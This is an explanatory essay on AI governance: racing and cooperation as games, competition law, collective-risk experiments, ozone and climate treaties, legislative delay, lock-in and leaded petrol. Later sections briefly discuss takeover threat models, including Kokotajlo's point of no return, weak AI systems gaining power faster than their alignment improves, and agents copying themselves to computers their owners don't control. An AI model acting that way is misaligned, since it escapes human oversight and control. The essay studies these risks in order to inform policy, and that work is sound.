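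Some authors think governments have misjudged their own interests. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, racing to build it would also raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control. It describes the situation as a trust dilemma, much like a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A government that treats its rival's speed as fixed would overlook this effect.

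Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled both possibilities. Abraham, Kavner and Moon analyse the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Neither game permanently describes AI development, because the payoffs depend on each side's beliefs, which can change.

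### How to make caution pay

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: all of them gain more from mutual caution.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it is cautious and others are not.
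- Low advantage: a company gains less by overtaking cautious rivals.
- Shared downside: all of them do worse if nobody is cautious.

Trust is how likely A thinks B is to be cautious, and the other four conditions correspond to A's four payoffs in the two games' tables. Exposure, for example, is A's payoff when it is cautious and B is fast, which is −260 at a 20% risk. If the developers agreed in advance to share some of the benefits of a safe superintelligence, that payoff might improve to −200. A would then choose caution if it thought B was at least 17% likely to be cautious, down from 44%. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on safety research, and opening AI development to more outside oversight.

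At a 5% risk, penalties or conditional commitments can change A's best choice, but more trust alone can't. Under a conditional commitment, B promises to be cautious for as long as A is, and to speed up if A does. If B always notices in time, A can no longer get the 50 points for speeding ahead alone, and has to choose between 0 for staying cautious and −45 for speeding up.

| Measure at a 5% risk | A's payoff against a cautious B: caution / speed | A's payoff against a fast B: caution / speed | A's best choice |
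|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 50 | −140 / −45 | Speed |
| Certain fine of 60 for speed | 0 / −10 | −140 / −105 | Whatever B chooses |
| Certain fine of 100 for speed | 0 / −50 | −140 / −145 | Caution |
| Fine of 100, with a 60% chance of detection | 0 / −10 | −140 / −105 | Whatever B chooses |
| B's conditional promise, with a 40% chance of noticing in time | 0 / 12 | – | Speed |
| B's conditional promise, with an 80% chance of noticing in time | 0 / −26 | – | Caution |

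A fine of 60 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the developers still need to trust each other. A fine of 100 makes caution A's better choice whatever B does, but only if inspectors reliably catch offenders. B's promise works without a fine if B has more than a 53% chance of noticing in time. At a 20% risk, A loses by overtaking a cautious rival even without a fine, so inspections would help mainly by raising each side's confidence that the other will be cautious above 44%.

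Takeoff speed affects whether rivals can detect a secret project in time to respond. If the project takes two years to produce a decisive lead, inspectors who visit every few months will probably find it, and the other side can respond. If it takes two weeks, they probably won't find it in time, and the promise to respond won't deter anyone. Ash's objection is therefore strongest for a fast takeoff. Slower progress gives rivals a better chance of enforcing a bargain themselves, provided they have agreed on what to inspect.

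### What competition law permits

Companies that want to agree to be cautious also face a legal problem. Any company may slow down on its own, but in the United States the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact among leading AI developers to delay better products could lead to a lawsuit, and good intentions may not be an adequate defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

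European Union law also restricts such agreements, but it exempts some that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are necessary. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient models. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement to pause AI would resemble both cases, since it would remove a dangerous product from the market and hold back a technology customers want.

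Public statements carry some risk too. A company may be sincere when it announces that it will pause if its competitors do, but regulators could read a series of matching announcements as evidence of an agreement.

Other forms of cooperation are easier to defend. American law treats joint research ventures more leniently, and companies that register one face lower damages if they lose a case. Rivals in the United States can generally lobby together for a law that would bind them all. They might also let an independent auditor examine their models and report only whether each one meets a standard, so they don't have to exchange commercial plans. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version of this in 2023 in which several developers would use the same auditor and all pause certain work if one model failed a test for dangerous abilities. They warned that the scheme would still have to comply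 with competition law.

The safest legal option is for a government to require the precautions. Companies then don't need to agree among themselves, and the government can impose the fine needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma. But a national law can't bind a foreign rival, so two governments in a race may still need a treaty and a way to check that both are keeping it.

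## Is a gradual harm harder to agree on than a sudden one?

A treaty on AI has to specify what both sides will stop doing, and when. That seems easier if the danger is a single event everyone can picture than if harm builds up through thousands of small decisions, none of which is obviously the one to forbid. Experiments on cooperation partly support this, but a sudden danger is also hard to agree on if nobody knows what would set it off.

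### A game about a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, students chose whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into their group's climate fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the group's members kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all. The probability of loss, which they knew from the start, was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

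Each student's fair share of the target was €20. The table compares what a student kept if everyone paid that share with what a student could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Kept if all pay €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups were better off failing, and at 50%, failing or succeeding made no difference on average. Only the 90% version tests whether people fail to prevent a loss that is clearly worth preventing. Half the groups in that version failed, even though the danger was sudden and they knew exactly how much avoiding it would cost.

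Later groups have often done better. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues repeated the 90% version with members of the public at a fair in Barcelona, and all 24 groups reached the target (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, 2018). They paid more than their fair share in the early rounds and stopped once the target was safe, whereas the successful groups in 2008 fell behind and caught up at the end. All 26 groups in which some people started with more money than others also succeeded, though the poorest players gave up about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%.

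*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar game that 286 people played over 28 daily rounds, in a new group of six each day. Groups reached the target 75% of the time when the risk of loss was 90%, and 48% when it was 60%. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) reports similar success rates when the experiment was repeated with 293 new people in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

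At a 90% risk, the share of groups that succeeded has ranged from half to all, depending on who played and how. We can't infer from these rates how often governments would succeed. The finding that people cooperate more when the loss is more likely is more reliable, since it appeared both in 2008 and when Szekely and colleagues changed the risk for the same players halfway through.

Larger groups also fail more often in these games. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), students in China faced a 50% risk of loss if their group missed its target. Just over half of the groups of three reached the target, compared with about a third of the groups of seven and a tenth of the groups of eleven. When players could share answers between rounds to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected the group to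 succeed, the rates rose to over 90%, about 60% and about 20%. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same results in two repeats, one with people from 33 countries.

### Why it matters where the danger lies

The players in these games knew how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't. The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and €20 that they couldn't spend. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, to represent the benefit of slightly milder climate change. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but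 the pledges weren't binding.

Cooperation collapsed when the students were unsure where the threshold was, but not when they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance.

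A student who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95, the €1 price minus the €0.05 the student would have got back. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is on course to buy exactly 150. If one student withholds a chip, the group misses the threshold and that student loses €15. The same is true for every student, so nobody has a reason to cheat.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group is on course to buy the 200 chips needed to be completely safe. Withholding one expensive chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15. The student still saves €0.95, so it pays to withhold this chip, and then the next. If all ten students drop their expensive chips, the group buys only 100 and disaster is certain. At that point even the cheap chips aren't worth buying for a selfish player, since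 each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05. If nobody bought any chips, everyone would end up with €16, compared with €30 if they had each bought 20.

By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by comparing five ranges.

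| Threshold | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the others had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one had a 7% chance |

Cooperation broke down where the expected loss fell below the €0.95 saving, and fewer students kept their promises. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but only 18% did when the range of possible thresholds was widest.

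### A direct test of gradual harm

None of these comparisons includes a purely gradual harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, added one by removing the €15 loss from the game. The only benefit of buying a chip was then that it paid each student €0.05. A cheap chip cost €0.10 and paid out €0.50 in total, so the group did best by buying all 100 cheap chips.

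Groups bought 49 chips on average when the harm was gradual, 77 when there was a sudden loss at an unknown threshold, and 151 when they knew the threshold was 150. The threat of a sudden loss therefore increased their effort even when they didn't know the threshold. But they needed 200 chips to be safe from an unknown threshold, so they bought only 39% of what would have been best for the group, compared with 49% for the gradual harm. They also lost far more by falling short than they did with the gradual harm. Judged against what was best for the group, a gradual harm in this game was harder to cooperate against than a sudden one with a known threshold, but no harder than a sudden one with an unknown threshold.

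People may cope better with an unknown threshold if they can watch one another and adjust. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play in groups of six for ten rounds instead of one. When groups knew that the target was $120, their average chance of avoiding disaster was 90%. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, the chance fell sharply to 42%, but stayed well above zero.

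Halfway through the game, some groups learned that the target was between $108 and $132. Their average chance of success was 61%, up from 42%, but the difference could have been luck. Learning that the target was between $84 and $156 didn't help. Even with the narrower range, only two groups in ten paid the full $132, which would have guaranteed success for about $2 more per person than the $120 they typically aimed for.

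### From students to governments

Governments differ from students playing with €31 in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. They can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheats, none of which Barrett and Dannenberg's players could do. But they have unequal wealth and answer to voters who may not live to see the damage, whereas the players in the games contributed money and bore any losses within the same hour or month.

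The reasoning behind the experiments probably carries over better than the success rates do. People are tempted to withhold a contribution when they would save more than the loss multiplied by the chance that their contribution decides the outcome. A large enough loss can therefore keep people contributing even if they don't know where the threshold is. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, everyone would have a reason to keep paying if the loss were more than €95 instead of €15. The loss from a danger such as human extinction might be large enough to have this effect even when the threshold is very uncertain.

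However, Barrett and Dannenberg's players all knew there was a threshold somewhere. If a player thought there was only a 10% chance that one existed, the loss would have to exceed €950 to have the same effect. AI developers and governments disagree about whether there is a level of capability at which people would lose control, and about where it is. That disagreement may harm cooperation more than the gradual pace of progress does.

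### The ozone layer and the climate

Countries dealt very differently with two gradual environmental dangers. The first came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Each spray can did a tiny amount of damage, and the extra cases of skin cancer would appear years later.

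In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened this to an almost complete ban, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

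Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes were feasible, and large producers could hope to sell them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a shared fund to help them switch.

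The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 by letting it keep using a cheap product, but costs it 2 in lost trade for every country that has joined. The country stays out if the treaty has three members, because it loses only 6 in trade, but joins if there are eight, because it would lose 16. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that trade restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt. To avoid starting with too few members, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's estimated consumption, had ratified it.

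Climate change is much harder to deal with. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, every country burns them, and for most of the time governments have been negotiating, the alternatives have cost more. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target, and paid no penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no punishment for missing them. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

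The climate negotiations resemble the games with an unknown threshold. In 2009, governments agreed to try to keep warming below 2°C, but their voluntary pledges were too small to meet that goal. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists do not agree that 2°C is where dangerous change begins. A country that emits slightly more than it promised can't tell whether it has made any difference.

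But lower costs, fewer producers and stronger enforcement explain more of the difference between the two negotiations than an unknown threshold does, because nobody knew of a precise threshold for ozone loss either. A later change to the Montreal Protocol supports this view. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which barely affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed in Kigali to phase down these gases, and more than 160 countries have since ratified the agreement. The harm was the same gradual warming that the Paris Agreement deals with, but there were again few producers, usable substitutes existed, and the treaty already had a fund and rules on trade.

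The ozone case does include one fairly sudden event, the discovery of the hole over Antarctica. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the negotiators set it aside because nobody had yet established what caused it. Still, the hole may have made voters and politicians more willing to act. Climate change had no single image as easy to understand. With so few cases, we can't say how much this mattered.

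### Dangers that depend on one decision

Another advantage of some sudden dangers is that experts can examine the dangerous act before anyone does it. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could become hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set off a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe and other physicists on the American bomb project calculated that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. The project continued, and its first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues again found that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but they recommended more work because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

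Physicists carried out similar reviews before switching on two particle colliders, at Brookhaven in the United States in 2000 and at CERN, near Geneva, in 2008. Some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. The reviewers' best evidence came from cosmic rays, which for billions of years have hit the Earth, the Moon and other bodies with at least as much energy as the colliders produce, without destroying them.

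In each case, reviewers had one act to examine and a deadline, and an organisation could cancel the plan. This made the danger easier to study, but it doesn't show that a sudden danger is easier to agree on, because the reviewers concluded that the risk was negligible and nobody had to give up a bomb or a collider. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later wrote that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than taking a real chance of destroying humanity. Because of the calculations, he didn't have to persuade anyone else of that during the war.

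Reviews of a single act can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT. The bomb produced about 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The larger explosion spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

In a gradual AI takeoff, developers could review each new system before they train or release it, but they would have less evidence than physicists had when they assessed the safety of particle colliders. Cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions billions of times, and there is no such natural record for superintelligent AI. And if the danger comes from many systems that people gradually come to depend on, there may be no single decision to review.

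### What gradual progress changes

Gradual harms are therefore harder to agree on mainly because of the problems that tend to come with them. A slow danger often has no known trigger, and each contributor can plausibly say that its own share makes no difference. People also have to make sacrifices now to prevent harm that may come much later. These problems can be separated from speed, as the ozone negotiations show. A danger that arrives suddenly at an unknown point also has the first two problems, and leaves less time to deal with them.

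Agreement can even be easier to reach when a harm develops slowly. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol first promised only to halve their use of CFCs, then agreed to stronger measures as the evidence improved and substitutes became available. If the damage had been complete within two years of the first warning, they would have had to ban CFCs before they knew whether they could do without them.

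AI resembles ozone depletion in some respects and climate change in others. A few companies build the most capable systems, and they depend on advanced chips from even fewer manufacturers, so governments could use trade restrictions against countries that refused to join an agreement. But AI is useful throughout the economy, and nobody has a safer substitute that is equally powerful and cheap. Governments may also expect a military advantage from AI, which no country expected from ozone-depleting chemicals.

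Governments can agree on a limit without first discovering a natural threshold. Negotiators set the dates and quantities in the Montreal Protocol by bargaining, and they could set a limit on the computing power used to train an AI system in the same way. Inspectors could then tell whether a developer had broken the agreement. But going slightly over the limit would not cause an immediate disaster, so fear of disaster would not stop developers from doing it, and the agreement would still need penalties.

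## Why is a gradual process hard to stop once it is under way?

Even after governments agree on a limit, they need time to turn it into law and enforce it, and the problem may grow while they do. A danger that builds up over years can still outpace the response if it takes even longer to get from the first usable evidence of the danger to an effective measure against it. Stopping it may also become harder every year, because people build businesses, careers and habits around the technology that causes it.

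### How far a problem grows while a law passes

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) during a response that takes *R* months. The table uses two doubling times close to those METR has reported for its time horizon, plus a slower one for comparison. A major law could realistically take three years. The last column covers the 63 months from the first proposal for the European Union's AI Act to the date officials could enforce its rules on the most general AI models.

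| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Growth in 63 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold | about 55,000-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 6.2-fold |

If a quantity becomes dangerous at 1,000 and doubles every four months, lawmakers who need three years to pass a law have to start when it is about 2, when few people would see a problem. They could wait until it reached about 350 if it doubled every two years.

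Lawmakers who finished in eighteen months instead of three years would face 23-fold growth instead of 512-fold. If they still took three years, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight would have the same effect, because total growth depends only on the number of doublings before they finish.

However, danger doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as a benchmark score. If an AI agent's time horizon rises from one hour to 512 hours, it can finish tasks that take a person about three months, but that doesn't make it 512 times as dangerous. The danger also depends on who can use the agent, what they ask it to do and how good other people's defences are. The danger might barely change for years, then rise sharply when agents learn to do one particular thing, such as copying themselves to computers their owners don't control. The growth in time horizons may also level off. The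 arithmetic shows how out of date a law's evidence may be when the law takes effect, but it is little help in predicting how much harm will happen in the meantime.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The original proposal had no such rules.

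Companies had to follow those rules from August 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

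Other parts of the Act will take longer. Most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due in August 2026. In June the Council approved a delay until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. The last of these dates is more than seven years after the proposal. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up the authorities they needed, and that the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again.

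The dates had not moved again by late November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was preparing forms for the December 2027 deadline. The Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents, an early step that could lead to evaluations and fines. An open letter in the same newsletter complained that the strictest duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves.

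The EU can move faster, though. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December, less than seven months later. The harm was easy to describe, and negotiators could add the ban to an existing law. Much of the earlier delay came from creating that law and its institutions, which the EU won't have to do again. A legislature can therefore respond faster to future problems by setting up an agency and giving it powers before knowing exactly how the agency will use them.

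### Collingridge's dilemma

Lawmakers could also avoid delay by acting before a technology spreads, but they would then know less about its effects. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much of the economy and daily life depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

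Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer technologies they can correct later, make mistakes easy to detect, and limit the harm they do.

Keeping an older alternative available can be worthwhile even when a new technology is probably safe. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology will prove harmful enough that it must be removed, but clear evidence will take ten years. Removing it then would cost 80. Banning it today would cost little, but would probably mean giving up something useful and safe. The government could instead spend 3 on keeping the older alternative available, which would cut the later cost from 80 to 20. The expected saving is 10% of 60, or 6, twice the 3 spent.

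### Where lock-in comes from

Lock-in occurs when changing course has become so hard that it no longer happens. Jedlička notes that lock-in often has little to do with whether a technology is the best available. Habits, past spending and the need to fit in with everyone else can preserve a choice made almost by accident. Early decisions about how to train AI models and whether to publish them may have similarly lasting effects.

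Sunk investment makes a process harder to stop because, once a system is built, continuing to use it can be cheaper than switching to an alternative that would have cost less from the start. If an automated system costs 200 to build and 20 a year to run, ten years of service cost 400, while a human team at 35 a year costs 350. Once the company has built the system, however, ten more years cost only 200, so it makes sense to keep it even though building it was a mistake. Opponents of a project therefore have the best chance of stopping it before construction starts. By the US elections of November 2026, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centre development, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. AI hardware may create weaker lock-in than a refinery does, because companies usually write off servers within about six years. Each replacement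 is a chance to stop, although the buildings and power lines last much longer.

Reliance on AI can be hard to reverse because people lose the skills to do the work themselves. A company can switch off an AI system in a day, but training a surgeon takes years. Suppose a profession has 10,000 members, of whom 300 retire each year, and it stops training newcomers because AI seems about to take over. After ten years, 7,000 are left. If training then resumes and takes eight years, membership falls to 4,600 before the first new members arrive. The evidence that AI weakens skills is still narrow, and the Polish colonoscopy study didn't test how quickly the doctors could recover their skill, which matters more than the initial loss for how hard the change is to reverse.

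**Dependent users.** When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users who had become attached to GPT-4o's personality protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Jedlička expects such attachments to matter more as people use AI for company and care. The protests only delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal, however. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after most users had moved to newer models. That was one model with a replacement available. Withdrawing every model of that kind would affect far more people, as well as companies that have built products on them.

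An industry gains political power as it grows, because it has more money for campaigns and more people whose income depends on it. Jedlička counts owners, employees, service firms and infrastructure providers in this group. In the 2026 US elections, a network called Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation of AI, spent at least $54 million. At least 41 of the 48 candidates it backed for Congress won, but many had safe seats and might have won anyway. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

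These results suggest that the AI industry is influential but divided, and that its money hasn't won over the public. However, NDTV Profit notes that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. A bill has to pass the House of Representatives, win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a presidential veto. If it had an independent 60% chance at each stage, it would become law only about 22% of the time. The same obstacles face an industry that wants Congress to replace strict state laws with weaker federal ones, so they protect whatever rules already exist. When a technology spreads without any rules, the difficulty of passing new ones benefits its makers.

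### A century of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows how several of these mechanisms can delay action one after another. In the early 1920s, American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Workers who handled the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon developed convulsions, and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Mielke (2018) quotes the speech in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* and adds that the prediction had come true by 1950.

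Companies stopped production only briefly. One reason was the ignorance Collingridge described. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that wider use might change that conclusion. Mielke notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to study its effects on the population.

But ignorance explains only part of the first delay. Rosner and Markowitz show in *A 'Gift of God'?* that experts, officials and company leaders were already arguing about the danger of leaded gasoline in the 1920s. Officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the danger for the sake of the growing oil and car industries. Kovarik (2005) adds in *Ethyl lead gas history* that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead.

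The industry then prolonged the delay for decades, mainly by controlling the evidence. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the first American rule to limit lead in petrol on health grounds, explain in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) that the industry was the main funder of research on lead and health and could restrict what scientists published. Most studies before the early 1970s therefore favoured the industry. Until 1970, there was also no federal agency with a clear duty to protect the public from environmental hazards. Meanwhile, the country grew more dependent on lead. About 90% of American petrol contained it, and carmakers sold high-compression engines that needed either lead or a better grade of fuel.

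The newly created Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol in February 1972. Companies that had invested in lead said that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, and the oil shortage of 1973 made any change to petrol look politically impossible. Other government departments also opposed the rule. The agency issued it in December 1973, after an environmental group went to court to force a decision, but a lawsuit by the lead industry kept it from taking effect until 1976. In the end, only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rules.

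Catalytic converters helped to break the lock-in. New American cars had them from 1975 to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins them. Carmakers therefore needed unleaded petrol, so the lead industry now faced another powerful industry as well as a few young officials. Leaded petrol stayed on sale because older cars still depended on it, and the United States banned it for road vehicles only in 1996. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, mostly because of the change in petrol.

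Many poorer countries took longer. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, when large economies such as China and India had already stopped using it. The remaining sellers of the lead additive had a strong interest in keeping their last customers. One of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars. Its service stations stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) estimates that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths.

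Refiners still knew how to make petrol without lead, so lost skills played no obvious part in any of these delays. A society that had forgotten how to do without AI would face an extra delay.

### The point of no return

People can lose their last good chance to prevent a catastrophe years before it happens. In *The date of AI takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that people planning for AI risk should care about the date when that chance is lost. He calls it the point of no return, the day when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do so significantly. He thinks it might come before world output doubles within a four-year period, and so before Christiano's test would register even a slow takeoff.

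In one of Kokotajlo's examples, many weak AI systems in the economy drive a slow takeoff. Their capabilities improve faster than their alignment, but they earn so much money that nobody can win a political fight to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. In another example, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. In both examples, people could lose the chance to stop the process before any AI is able to defeat humanity.

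Lock-in brings the point of no return closer. Suppose a catastrophe will happen in fifteen years unless people stop it, and the response would take three years if they began today. Without lock-in, they could wait until year 12. But if lock-in adds six months to the response for every year they wait, they have to start by year 8, when the response would take seven years. Life may still look normal then, because the catastrophe is seven years away.

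Nobody in that example could be sure that year 8 was the last chance, just as society in the resilience model crossed its threshold without noticing. There may not even be a single last chance. Kokotajlo accepts that people could lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. In that case, it is more useful to ask how much influence people lose with each year of delay than whether it is too late.

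### Can people still withdraw an entrenched technology?

People have withdrawn entrenched technologies many times, so a technology is not impossible to stop just because it is widespread. Every country eventually removed lead from petrol, and the Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of CFCs. Even when people keep using a technology because they need to stay compatible with each other, they can switch together if they agree on a date. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways in the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days so that their trains could run on the lines used elsewhere.

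A slow process also gives people more chances to stop it. If they have a 10% chance each year, their chance of success is 19% over two years and 88% over twenty. But this assumes that later chances are as good as early ones. If lock-in reduces the yearly chance by a fifth each year, from 10% to 8%, then to 6.4% and so on, their chance of success over twenty years is only about 40%. That is still much better than the roughly 17% they would have over two years, but nearly all of it comes in the first ten years, and later years add very little.

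The chance of stopping a gradual process in any given year can also rise. It rose for leaded petrol in the 1970s, when scientists had better measurements and the government had an agency that could act on them. So the outcome depends on whether people's understanding and institutions improve faster than the technology becomes entrenched.

AI might be harder to withdraw than leaded petrol was. Refiners had a substitute for lead, carmakers stood to gain from the change, and regulators did not need lead to do their own work. If officials come to rely on AI to analyse evidence, draft rules and detect violations, they may need the technology in order to restrict it. They could reduce that problem by keeping some staff who can do the work themselves, like the government that pays 3 to keep an alternative available.

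Withdrawing a harmful product also comes too late to prevent some of the harm. Lead from car exhausts remains in the soil of older American cities, and Mielke found that children there were still absorbing it decades after leaded petrol had gone. A society can recover from that kind of damage, at a cost. But we can't infer from leaded petrol whether people could recover after losing control of the institutions they would use to change course.

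## Do warning incidents make AI developers and governments change course?

A warning incident is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a change of course. For example, five refinery workers died in the early years of leaded petrol, yet companies paused production only briefly. People who expect slow AI progress to be safer are counting on warning incidents to have more effect than these deaths did. Garfinkel hoped developers would stop building systems that kept failing in confusing ways, and Carlsmith expects people to notice and correct many early failures.

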